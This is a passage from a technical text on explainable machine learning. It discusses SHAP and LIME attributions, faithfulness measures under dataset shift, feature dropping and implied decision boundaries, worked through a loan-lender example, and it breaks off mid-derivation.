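Laberge and colleagues fitted 540 trees to 60 models trained on six datasets. Attributions are smaller in smaller regions, because each person is compared with more similar people, and smaller attributions tend to differ less. To rule this out as the explanation for lower disagreement, they compared their FD-Trees with random splits and with ordinary decision trees that group similar predictions. The ordinary trees shrank the attributions most, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement more.

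On the Adult dataset, every FD-Tree for a random forest first separated married from unmarried people. Among older people, age counted against a high-income prediction for those who were married and in favour of it for those who weren't. A single curve for age would have hidden this difference. For a model of bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and the average curves gave it no importance. The trees separated working days from other days, which revealed rush-hour peaks on working days and an afternoon peak on other days.

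In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to differences between marginal and conditional value functions by looking for regions where features are nearly independent. The table shows how much disagreement remained with these regions, compared with using none, for a gradient-boosted model of bicycle rentals.

| Source of disagreement | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
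|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions between features | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Marginal or conditional averaging | 36% | 16% | 11% |

These figures have no comparison with random splits, so part of the reduction may come from having smaller regions.

Regions work best when an effect changes abruptly. If project lengths were spread evenly from two years below average to two years above, one split would remove three quarters of the variation in the slopes. But in the region with longer projects, an extra year on the loan would still add between 0 and 2 points. More splits would narrow this range, but the reader would have to keep track of more regions.

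Where a region has no interactions left, a reader can safely generalise within it, because the same change to a feature has the same effect on everyone who stays in the region after the change. An alternative is to treat interacting features as one. Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that removing interactions between groups of features leaves a single explanation that is best on every faithfulness measure they consider. With this grouping, Carla would get +2 for the combination of loan and project length, but she couldn't tell from this whether to ask for a longer loan.

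### When a small average justifies dropping a feature

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values for each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. But Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can have a SHAP value of exactly zero at every point in the dataset and still affect the predictions. Their example uses data arranged in a ring, but a dataset with only three kinds of loan applicant can show the same thing.

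Suppose a lender's model uses the number of earlier loans an applicant has had from that lender and whether the applicant is a returning customer. A third of applicants are new, a third have had one loan, and a third have had two.

| Earlier loans | Score if new | Score if returning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (impossible) |
| 1 | −5 (impossible) | 1 |
| 2 | 5 (impossible) | −1 |

The number of loans determines whether the lender approves a returning customer, yet its marginal SHAP value is zero for every real applicant. For an applicant with one earlier loan, if SHAP adds the number of loans first, it fills in customer status from the reference data, where a third of people are new. The expected score is then (−5 + 1 + 1)/3 = −1, which is 1 below the average score of zero. If SHAP adds customer status first, the expected score stays at zero, and the number of loans then raises it by 1. The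 two effects, −1 and +1, cancel out. A lender that dropped the number of loans could no longer tell which returning customers to approve.

The cancellation depends on scores for people who can't exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that earlier researchers exploited the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair. To fix it, they shuffle each column of the data separately, so that the data include the impossible combinations, then compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows and average the absolute values. In the example, the average for the number of loans rises from 0 to about 0.67, so the lender would keep the feature.

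They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the model doesn't depend on it for any of those combinations. For small values, the guarantee is weaker. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, there are d features, and the average for one feature is at most ε, then some function g of the other features satisfies

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] < d²ε

A similar result covers KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, with an extra term for sampling error.

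The bound is useful only when the averages are very small. With ten features and an average of 0.001, it allows a mean squared error of up to 0.1. Always predicting 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.25, so the bound stops being useful once the average reaches 0.0025. The error is also averaged over shuffled rows, and it could be larger for real people if they make up a small share of the possible combinations. Shuffling may also lead an analyst to keep a feature that matters only in impossible cases.

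Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for selecting features and say better methods exist. Their guarantee applies only to the model being explained, because retraining can produce a model that relies on different features.

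## Whether attributions carry over to new datasets

Suppose the lender opens a branch in another city and uses the same model there. In its first city, the lender found that the attributions match the model's behaviour, that debt matters more than income, and that SHAP is the most faithful method for its applicants. Any of these findings could fail in the new city while the other two hold.

With the original linear model, the attributions stay faithful because each SHAP value is still the weight times the distance from the average, but the order of the features can change. If applicants at home typically differ from the average by 10 thousand in both income and debt, the average absolute SHAP value is 20 for income and 40 for debt. If applicants in the new city typically differ from their own average by 25 thousand in income and 5 thousand in debt, the values are 50 and 20, which puts income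 first.

### Faithfulness on unfamiliar text

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested whether a model's attributions stay faithful on datasets it was not trained on. They used the language model BERT and six review datasets in two groups of three. They trained a model on one dataset and then, without retraining it, computed attributions for reviews from that dataset and the other two in its group.

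Their first measure, comprehensiveness, masks the highest-scoring words R and records how far the model's probability for its predicted class falls. Sufficiency keeps only those words. (Dasgupta and colleagues use the same name for a different measure.) Both compare the fall with the one that results from blanking out the whole review:

comprehensiveness = [p(all words) − p(all but R)] / [p(all words) − p(blank)]

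sufficiency = 1 − [p(all words) − p(only R)] / [p(all words) − p(blank)]

Higher scores are better for both. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged the scores over four sizes of R, from the top 2% of words to the top 50%.

Comprehensiveness was higher on unfamiliar reviews than on reviews like those the model was trained on in 41 of the 60 combinations of attribution method, training set and unfamiliar test set. The researchers had expected faithfulness to drop on unfamiliar reviews, as accuracy does. The table shows comprehensiveness for models trained on Yelp's reviews of businesses. Scaled attention takes the weights that a language model uses to combine words and multiplies each weight by its gradient. The random column shows the results when every word is given a random score.

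| Test reviews | Model's F1 | Random | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (home) | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SST (film reviews, single sentences) | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

DeepLift's margin over random scores stays at 0.04 on unfamiliar reviews, even though its raw score rises. The margin over random grew in only 21 of the 60 combinations. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the raw increases misleading and recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar data only if it beats random scores there. Some methods failed to do so in another test, where a model trained on reviews of musical instruments was tested on reviews of groceries. Random scores reached 0.27, while DeepLift got 0.25 and plain attention 0.22. Scaled attention beat random scores in every test.

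Under this formula, a score can rise without any gain in faithfulness. Suppose a model gives a familiar review a probability of 0.95 and a blank one 0.50, so the largest possible fall is 0.45. Masking the top words lowers the probability by 0.09, for a comprehensiveness of 0.20, and masking random words lowers it by 0.045, for 0.10. The model is less sure about an unfamiliar review and gives it 0.75, so the largest possible fall is only 0.25. Masking the top words now lowers the probability by 0.075, which is less than before, but comprehensiveness rises to 0.30. If masking random words lowers the probability by 0.05, the random score rises to 0.20, and the margin between the two scores is still 0.10.

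Even with a random baseline, whether attributions appear to carry over can depend on whether scores are compared with the baseline by difference or by ratio. DeepLift's margin over random is constant in the table, but its ratio to random falls from 1.33 on the original dataset to 1.21 on IMDB.

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) used the ratio in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* to test eight attribution methods. They trained models on older texts and found that, on newer ones, faithfulness rose for some methods and fell for others. On Yelp, scaled attention scored more than 2.16 times as high as random on both measures in every period, while LIME and GradientSHAP did not beat random. Accuracy declined over time on three of the six datasets, but faithfulness fell with it for only a few methods. A lender therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy over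 time whether its attributions are still faithful.

How a model is trained may matter more than the distance between datasets. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) used the same six datasets but trained the models to resist small changes in the input. For a model trained on SST and tested on IMDB, the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.28 to 0.58, while that of random scores fell from 0.23 to 0.19. But the training also masked low-scoring words and taught the model to keep its attention on the others, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

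If the lender retrains its model on applicants from the new city, it also has to decide what to do with explanations it has already issued. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied this problem using a model that flags unusual card payments. In each of four later periods, the distributions of 54% to 70% of the 376 features had changed, but the features' relationship to fraud hadn't detectably changed. Ozechi trained a new model on each period, then replaced a payment's five highest-scoring features with typical values and measured how much the model's output changed. The old model's explanations still identified features that affected the new models' output, but they were consistently less faithful than fresh explanations. The gap didn't widen over time. The test covers only part of each explanation, since the top five features held about 18% of the total importance.

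### Why removing features blurs the measurement

All these tests compare the model's prediction for a real input with its prediction for an altered one, which may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, a model trained on complete reviews has had no training on fragments like "The … was …". *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that the model can't have learned from data how to treat such an input, so its output depends largely on its initial tendencies and training settings. If the probability falls after masking "wonderful", the cause may be the loss of the evidence that word provided or the gap itself.

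The problem gets worse as more of the input is removed. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) argues this for deletion tests on images, where the later part of the curve comes from images so damaged that the model's probabilities are unreliable. The problem also affects tests that keep only the explanation. In *GInX-Eval* (2023), the fragments that explained why a molecule was toxic looked more like non-toxic molecules to the model, so a fragment could get a poor score even if it contained exactly the right atoms.

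Removal-based scores are harder to interpret on a new dataset, because even the complete inputs are unfamiliar to the model. A change in the score then mixes a change in faithfulness with a change in how the model reacts to gaps. Comparing with random removal helps, because it leaves the same number of gaps. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) makes this comparison on 30 sales histories drawn at random from 174,685. Masking the top-ranked positions degraded the forecast much faster than masking random ones. The correction is imperfect because random gaps are scattered, while the most important words or pixels are often next to each other. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that removal-based scores are also easy to inflate on purpose.

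One remedy is to train the model on randomly masked inputs so that it learns to handle missing features. This works for a new model but doesn't help evaluate one already in use. Another is ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on the rest, and measures how much accuracy falls. But the new model may rely on other features. If ROAR deletes income from the lender's data, for example, the new model can use tax paid instead. Accuracy wouldn't fall, and income would look unimportant even though the original model depended on it.

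Retraining also lets the new model use information from the shape of the gaps. If the deleted pixels form the outline of a bird, the model can recognise the outline. ROAD (remove and debias) avoids retraining and tries to prevent this leak by filling each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* that the filled-in pixels still have values, which the model may not treat as neutral.

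### Whether the same features matter at another site

Whether attributions carry over matters to hospitals because they often adopt models developed elsewhere. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, a 2022 survey, reports that when a model performs worse at a new site, its feature importances generally differ greatly there too. This claim comes from one study of six American health systems, *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*. In it, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) used records of 153,821 hospital stays at one system to train and test a model that predicts kidney injury within 48 hours. For moderate or severe injury, the model's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a patient who will develop the injury above one who won't) was 0.81 on later patients at the home system and between 0.68 and 0.80 at the other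 five.

Song and colleagues then fitted a new model at each site and compared the 100 most important features. Age, height, body mass index and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, were important everywhere. Many drugs and laboratory tests were important at only one or two sites. Haemoglobin, in models that left out the standard kidney tests, raised the predicted risk at one site, lowered it at another, and had no significant effect at the other four. (The results and the discussion disagree about which site had which effect.)

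Some of these differences came from record-keeping. The antibiotic vancomycin was the second most important variable at the home site, but the other five sites recorded it under different codes, so the home site's variable was missing from their data. From the rankings alone, a reader might conclude that vancomycin endangers the kidneys in one hospital and not in the rest. The hospitals also recorded blood glucose under different codes for different tests.

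The importance rankings come from separately fitted models, so the study doesn't show that the home model's own attributions changed at other sites. Retraining can reorder correlated features even when the patients are the same. Song and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the loss of performance and a measure of how much the data differed, computed on the home model's 13 most important variables, but they didn't correlate changes in importance with that loss. They chose 13 variables because that number gave the highest correlation, and they had only five external sites. In further tests with other home sites and types of model, the correlation still exceeded 0.9 for 16 of 18 models, so the relationship is probably real. It supports checking whether the important features have similar values at the new site, not whether they have the same importance there.

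Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, used gene-activity data to predict how strongly each gene transcript responded to an experiment. Feature importance stayed fairly similar between two cell lines but changed sharply between day 2 and day 7. Performance followed the same pattern. The rank correlation between a linear model's predictions and the measured response was 0.44 under the training conditions, 0.40 in the other cell line and 0.01 on day 7.

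Shoeibi and colleagues suggest using unstable feature importance as a warning that a model won't transfer. However, part of the collapse they report over time may come from how they defined the response, as the day 7 measurement minus the day 2 measurement. With that definition, high activity on day 2 tends to go with a low response, and high activity on day 7 with a high one, regardless of the biology.

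### Using a change in attributions as a signal

A lender often has to wait years to find out whether new borrowers repay, but it can compute attributions for them immediately. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, therefore use attributions to monitor a fixed model. They compute SHAP values for held-out data from the original population and for the new data, then train a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, the classifier does no better than guessing, and there is no sign of a shift. Otherwise, its weights show which features' attributions have changed.

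Their simplest example is the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the original data, x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, so monitoring only the predictions would not reveal the change. The SHAP values do reveal it if they are computed with the original reference data. Those for x₁ ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 and now range from 0.5 to 1.5, while those for x₂ fall by 1. The lender therefore has to keep the original reference data. With reference data from the new population, the SHAP values for both features would again range from −0.5 to 0.5 and would not show the change.

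Attributions can also reveal changes that don't show up in any single feature. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on the product of two features, like the lender's building-loan model, and then raised the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.2. Neither feature's own distribution changed, and standard tests on 50,000 rows found no difference. The same tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. When they shifted a feature that the model didn't use, the input data changed but the attributions didn't, so there was no false alarm.

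One test on census data used a model trained on Californians in 2014 to predict who had a commute of more than 20 minutes. Attributions for Californians in 2018 were the hardest to distinguish from those for the 2014 data, and attributions for Puerto Rico were the easiest. Citizenship status contributed most to the difference for Puerto Rico.

Attributions can shift between datasets even when they are exactly right, as they are for both populations in the x₁ + x₂ example. A shift also doesn't mean that the model has become less accurate, and a model can become less accurate without any shift. If a recession makes the same kinds of applicants default more often, their features, scores and attributions stay the same while the lender loses money. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such changes without knowing the outcomes.

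### How a small shift can defeat an explanation

An explanation that is nearly always right in one population can fail badly in another that differs only modestly. Suppose 98% of the lender's building-loan applicants have longer projects than average. The explanation "we approve people who want longer loans than average" then predicts 98% of decisions correctly. It is wrong about everyone with a short project, because the lender approves them only if they ask for short loans. If the new branch draws 80% of its applicants from the old population and the other 20% from people with short projects, the explanation is wrong about 21.6% of the branch's applicants.

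Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a general version. Let f_W be the true model, f_E a model built from the explanation, and P the original population. The theorem assumes that:

- the loss, a measure of prediction error, is always between 0 and B
- the average losses of f_E and f_W on P differ by at most ε₀
- there is a region A where the loss of f_E exceeds that of f_W by at least δ on average

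Now mix the old population with extra cases from A, which make up a share λ of the new population P′. Then

L(f_E, P′) − L(f_W, P′) ≥ λδ − ε₀

The proof takes a weighted average. The old population contributes at least −(1 − λ)ε₀ to the gap, and the extra cases contribute at least λδ. In the loan example, f_W is the lender's own model and the loss is 1 for each wrongly predicted decision, so ε₀ is 0.02, δ is 1 and λ is 0.2. The theorem guarantees a gap of at least 0.18, and the actual gap is 0.216.

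The argument depends on there being a region A where the explanation is wrong. Li argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, but the theorem doesn't apply to an explanation of the original linear model that gives the weights and one score, because that explanation leaves nothing out. The new dataset must also have a larger share of its inputs in A. At a branch with no short projects, the same explanation would look perfect.

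Li describes the true model as robust to the shift, but the theorem only limits the change in that model's loss to λB, which is larger than the gap the theorem guarantees. The theorem concerns predictions made from an explanation. A list of SHAP values doesn't make predictions for other people until a reader turns it into a rule, so the theorem applies to the reader's rule. Li proposes combining many explanations as a solution, but if the combination produces a single prediction for each input, it is also a model f_E, and the theorem applies to it if it has a region of systematic error.

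### Whether the best method stays the best

Even if every attribution needs fresh checking, the lender might hope to choose a method once and keep it. Duan and colleagues tested whether such a choice carries over between image settings, using eight attribution methods, six convolutional networks and four datasets of satellite pictures, food, everyday objects and places. They removed pixels in order of importance according to each method. With a good method, accuracy falls quickly when the most important pixels are removed first and slowly when the least important are removed first. They ranked the methods in each setting and counted two rankings as strongly consistent if their correlation was above 0.8.

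| What changed between the two rankings | Strongly consistent comparisons |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

The threshold is strict, since swapping first and fourth place among eight methods lowers the correlation to 0.79. But some changes in ranking were much larger. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, was among the best on one network trained on everyday objects and third from last when the same type of network classified food.

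Even when Duan and colleagues filled the gaps with ROAD, none of the rankings they compared were strongly consistent. They tested only four settings, and the network changed whenever the dataset did, so the effect of one can't be separated from the effect of the other.

Removal orders can disagree when an input contains redundant evidence. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough for a positive verdict. An explanation that highlights only "superb" scores perfectly if the test keeps only that word, but badly if the test removes it first, because "brilliant" still produces a positive verdict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds the same kind of conflict among published definitions of faithfulness, which can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Datasets differ in how much redundancy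 they contain, so a method that finds one sufficient feature may do well on one dataset and badly on another.

Rankings of attribution methods also depend on what replaces the removed features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows this for deletion tests and insertion tests, which restore features one at a time. The top-ranked method can differ between black pixels, blurred pixels and realistic filling.

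Duan and colleagues combined all 26 of their settings into one leaderboard, where the gradient multiplied by the input ranked first and Integrated Gradients second. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) draws on other studies and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that these two methods often scored poorly and SmoothGrad did better. The leaderboard's eight methods didn't include SmoothGrad, but its top two rankings are hard to reconcile with the low scores in the survey. Averaging over many settings gives a more stable ranking for those settings, but the lender's own setting may not resemble them.

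Training time made much less difference. Duan and colleagues compared the same network after 50, 100, 150 and 200 rounds of training and found almost the same rankings. A lender that trains its model for longer on the same applicants can probably keep its attribution method, but if it moves to another city, it should repeat the comparison with applicants from there.

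## Where a local linear explanation puts the decision boundary

A refused loan applicant usually wants to know how much she would have to change to be approved. A local surrogate seems to answer this, because a linear function reaches the approval threshold along a flat surface. This surface is the explanation's implied boundary, which is where a reader would place the model's decision boundary if they took the explanation as a description of the model.

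### From coefficients to a surface

Suppose a model outputs the probability of approval, and LIME, fitted to raw values, approximates it near an input x with g(u) = w · u + b. If the lender approves anyone above one half, the implied boundary is the set of inputs where

w · u + b = 0.5

With two features this is a line, and with three it is a plane. The surrogate's output changes fastest in the direction of w, where a step of length t changes it by t‖w‖. To reach the surface, the output has to change by |g(x) − 0.5|, so

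distance = |w · x + b − 0.5| / ‖w‖

In *XposedMIA*, Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to LIME's scaled features to estimate an input's distance from the model's decision boundary. They warn that the boundary of LIME's linear approximation may not match the model's, particularly where the model is highly nonlinear.

For the lender's original linear model, the boundaries coincide. The model's threshold is a score of 0, and its weights are 2 and −4. The applicant scores −20, so she is 20/√20, or about 4.47 thousand dollars, from the boundary. The nearest point on it is an income of 52 and a debt of 16.

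The coefficients give only the tilt of the implied boundary. Its position also depends on the intercept b, so a reader who sees only a bar chart of LIME scores can't tell how far away the boundary is.

### A band with two edges

Suppose another lender makes only medium-sized loans. The model outputs 1 when the amount requested, x, is between 2 and 4 (in tens of thousands of dollars), and 0 otherwise. The table shows the least-squares line fitted around each of several applicants, with every point in the neighbourhood weighted equally.

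| Amount requested | Neighbourhood | Slope | Implied boundary | Nearest real edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.3 | 1.26 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 4.2 | 3.7 to 4.7 | −1.26 | 4.04 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 0 | none | 2 and 4 |
| 1.55 | 1.05 to 2.05 | 0.29 | 3.13 | 2 |

The first applicant would conclude that she should ask for more, and the second that he should ask for less. Both are right, and each implied boundary is close to a real one. But if the first applicant assumes that asking for more always helps and asks for 4.5, the lender will refuse her again.

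For the applicant at 3, the refusals on either side balance out, so the surrogate's slope is zero. Its output is one third everywhere, so it predicts a refusal even for this applicant, whom the lender approves. No linear surrogate can place both edges of the approval range, because a straight line crosses one half at most once.

In the last row, the direction is right but the position is wrong. Only 5% of that neighbourhood falls inside the band, so the line rises slowly and reaches 0.5 at 3.5 times the distance to the real edge. For an applicant at 1.4 with a neighbourhood of the same width, no nearby request would succeed, so there would be no implied boundary.

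A decision tree with two splits could describe this band exactly. *FAT Forensics* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, 2019) describes a local surrogate that samples inputs from both classes and fits a tree to them. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces LIME's single line with several linear pieces and reports significantly lower error across all the datasets and classifiers it tested. More pieces can capture more edges, but the reader no longer gets one score per feature.

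### The overall shape instead of the nearest edge

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest on the half-moons dataset, 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents. They explained three of the forest's predictions with LIME's default settings and plotted the boundaries LIME implied next to the forest's actual boundary.

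The three implied boundaries had similar slopes, although the parts of the forest's boundary nearest the inputs ran in different directions. For one input, LIME's line sloped up even though the nearest part of the forest's boundary sloped down. All three lines resembled the line that would best separate the two crescents as a whole.

Laugel and colleagues argue that LIME's sampling can let features that matter across the whole dataset hide those that matter locally. LIME draws its samples from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, wherever the explained input is, and only then gives nearby samples more weight. To measure the effect, the researchers drew a circle around each explained input and tested how well the surrogate reproduced the forest's classes inside it. Agreement was significantly worse in small circles than in large ones, whereas a local explanation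 should agree best close to the input.

### Shrinking the neighbourhood

Laugel and colleagues found that narrowing LIME's weighting turned the line towards the local boundary, but not far enough. If the weighting becomes too narrow, the explanation can disappear.

In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data. With a width σ of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a score of zero because it chooses its samples without regard to σ. A sample at distance 1 has a weight of exp(−1/0.1²), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so almost all the weight is on the explained input, and a single point can't determine a slope.

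s-LIME draws samples at distances comparable to the width σ and weights them equally. As σ shrinks, the linear surrogate's coefficients converge to the model's gradient, if the gradient exists. For a small neural network trained on the COMPAS data, s-LIME's best average R² was 0.79, compared with 0.31 for LIME. (An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the model's output perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant.) The best width varied greatly between inputs. For three inputs to one deep network, it was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

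The improvement doesn't extend to decision trees and random forests. Their output is constant except where it jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a linear explanation fitted in a small enough neighbourhood correctly gives every feature a weight of zero. Gaudel and colleagues call such explanations useless and suggest a wider neighbourhood or a rule-based surrogate. The band model has the same problem.

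Even a smooth model with a flat boundary can have a badly misplaced implied boundary. Suppose the original lender converts its linear score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−score/5))

The applicant's score of −20 corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. A surrogate that matches the gradient of p at her input gives the boundary the correct orientation but places it $30,500 away, nearly seven times the true distance. The shortest route to that boundary would require her to earn $13,600 more and owe $27,300 less, although she owes only $20,000. The distance is too large because the probability curve is almost flat at 1.8%, and the surrogate extends this shallow slope to 50%. Fitting the surrogate to the score instead of the probability would remove the error.

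### Scores that change near the edges

Attributions near a class edge are especially sensitive to the size of the neighbourhood. For the applicant who requested 1.8, widening the neighbourhood from 1.3–2.3 to 0–3.6 cuts the slope from 1.26 to 0.41. Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, found the same effect in a model where one class lies between two regions of the other. Doubling the width of LIME's weighting substantially changed the relevant feature's score at two points near the edges, but left it the same at a third point well away from them.

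Their method, LINEX, fits surrogates to two or more samples of neighbours and combines them cautiously. With two samples, independent features and a loose enough limit on the total size of the coefficients, they prove that each feature gets:

- zero, if the two surrogates give it opposite signs
- the score closer to zero, if the signs agree

In one synthetic example, a feature's effect changed abruptly near the explained input. The feature scored −0.033 in a small neighbourhood and 0.084 in a larger one. Fitting one line to the samples from both neighbourhoods gave 0.029, while LINEX gave zero. A second feature, whose effect was steady, kept a score of 0.093.

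The rule prevents near-identical applicants from getting opposite advice about whether to raise or lower a feature. However, it makes the distance to the implied boundary less reliable. If the surrogate's output at the explained input stays the same, halving every coefficient doubles that distance. A feature with a score of zero has no effect on where the boundary lies.

LINEX can also miss the features that would flip a decision. Dhurandhar and colleagues took six pictures of clothing that seemed close to a class boundary and blanked out the 15% of pixels that each method ranked highest. Removing the pixels chosen by MeLIME, a version of LIME that uses more realistic samples, changed the predicted class in all six pictures, for instance from a sneaker to a sandal, while removing LINEX's changed it in none. They describe such failures as rare, and across the dataset LINEX's pixels affected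 predictions more than MeLIME's did. But the failures matter most for applicants seeking advice, because a small change could reverse the decision for people close to the boundary.

### Looking for the boundary first

Laugel and colleagues propose finding the nearest input with a different prediction and drawing the surrogate's samples around it. They used AUROC to compare this method with LIME in small spheres around the explained inputs, using random forests for four real datasets.

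| Dataset | LIME | LIME with narrower weighting | Samples around the nearest edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

These results are good evidence that the new surfaces are better oriented, but weaker evidence about their position, because AUROC depends only on the order of the surrogate's outputs. Adding 0.3 to every output would move the implied boundary without changing the AUROC.

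*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) explains why a surrogate can agree with the model on every nearby input and still miss the boundary. If the model puts the whole neighbourhood in one class, a surrogate can match it with any boundary that lies outside the neighbourhood. ABLE starts from 150 points near the input, pushes each one just across the model's boundary, and then pushes it back. The resulting pairs bracket the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to them. A logistic surrogate also accounts for the flattening of the probability curve that misled the applicant.

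Across six datasets and three types of neural network, the best version of ABLE had an average R² of 0.91, compared with 0.50 for LIME. Part of this gap may come from how the methods were tested, because Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on samples from its own neighbourhood, and a narrower neighbourhood is usually easier to fit. R² measures agreement with the model's probabilities near the input, so it doesn't show how far the implied boundary was from the model's actual boundary.

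More samples don't eliminate the error in a local linear explanation. On all four benchmarks in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), two alternatives to LIME for fitting a linear explanation had lower error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. Once there were enough samples, the remaining error came from describing the model with only five coefficients.

### Attributions computed at the boundary

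*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) applies the same idea to gradients. Its first method takes the gradient at the nearest boundary point x′ instead of at the input x. Its second, Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG), uses x′ as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

For the lender's first applicant, x′ is an income of 52 and a debt of 16. BIG attributes −4 to income and −16 to debt, which add up to her score of −20. On this linear model, the attributions show how much of the shortfall each feature accounts for along the shortest path to approval. They differ from her SHAP values of +10 and −40 because BIG's baseline is an applicant who only just qualifies.

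Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly an ordinary gradient can misjudge the tilt of the nearest boundary. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around x, and x′ lies within that area, then

‖n − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖

where n is the gradient at x′, which is perpendicular to the boundary there. On a linear model λ is zero, so the gradient gives the tilt exactly. On other models, the guarantee weakens as the boundary gets further away or the slope changes faster.

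The test used image classifiers trained to resist small changes in the input, which should have smoother boundaries. On ImageNet, the average difference between the two gradients was 8.48 for a standard network and 0.41 for a robust one. Some of this gap could be due to smaller gradients in the robust network, since the measure depends on length as well as direction.

BIG also assigned positive attributions more consistently to pixels inside an object's bounding box. On a standard network, it scored 0.87 on this measure, compared with 0.51 for Integrated Gradients. The single gradient at x′ scored no better than the ordinary gradient, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that one piece of the boundary isn't enough. These tests measure whether an attribution falls on the object, which is only indirect evidence about the boundary.

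Finding the exact nearest boundary point is computationally intractable for large networks of this kind. Wang and colleagues therefore run several searches and keep the closest point they find, but the true boundary may be nearer.

### Complex boundaries as a warning sign

Where the boundary is complicated, an explanation for one input may reveal little about its neighbours. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, turn this into a measure of uncertainty called GPEC. They take pairs of points m and m′ on the boundary and measure the shortest path between them that stays on it:

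similarity(m, m′) = exp(−λ · path length)

λ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The path is a straight line on a flat boundary and longer on a winding one, which lowers the similarity. To compare two inputs, GPEC averages this similarity over boundary points, giving more weight to those near each input. It then uses known explanations to predict the explanation at a new input, and reports high uncertainty if few of those explanations come from similar inputs.

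A synthetic test of GPEC used the boundary x₂ = 2cos(10/x₁), which oscillates faster and faster as x₁ approaches zero. GPEC's uncertainty estimates were highest for x₁ between −4 and 4, where the oscillations are. Three methods that mainly measure sampling or fitting error, including Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP, gave fairly uniform uncertainty estimates. An explanation can therefore have a narrow credible interval even where the boundary it implies is of little use.

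GPEC's uncertainty also fell when Hill and colleagues forced models to be simpler. On German Credit, it dropped from 2.67 to 0.25 as they increased the penalty on the size of the decision trees. On CIFAR-10, a penalty on large weights barely changed it, from 0.029 to 0.028. GPEC has to find representative points on the boundary, which is slow and imprecise for complex models. It can indicate that nearby explanations may differ, but it doesn't estimate how far an implied boundary is from the real one.

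### When an implied boundary is accurate

An implied boundary is exact if the model's score is linear and the surrogate recovers its weights and constant. For a curved model, its accuracy depends on how much the slope changes on the way to the surface. Suppose the surrogate matches the model's score and gradient at x, the implied boundary is a distance t away, and the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance. By Taylor's theorem, the model's real score at the nearest implied boundary point is within

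λt² / 2

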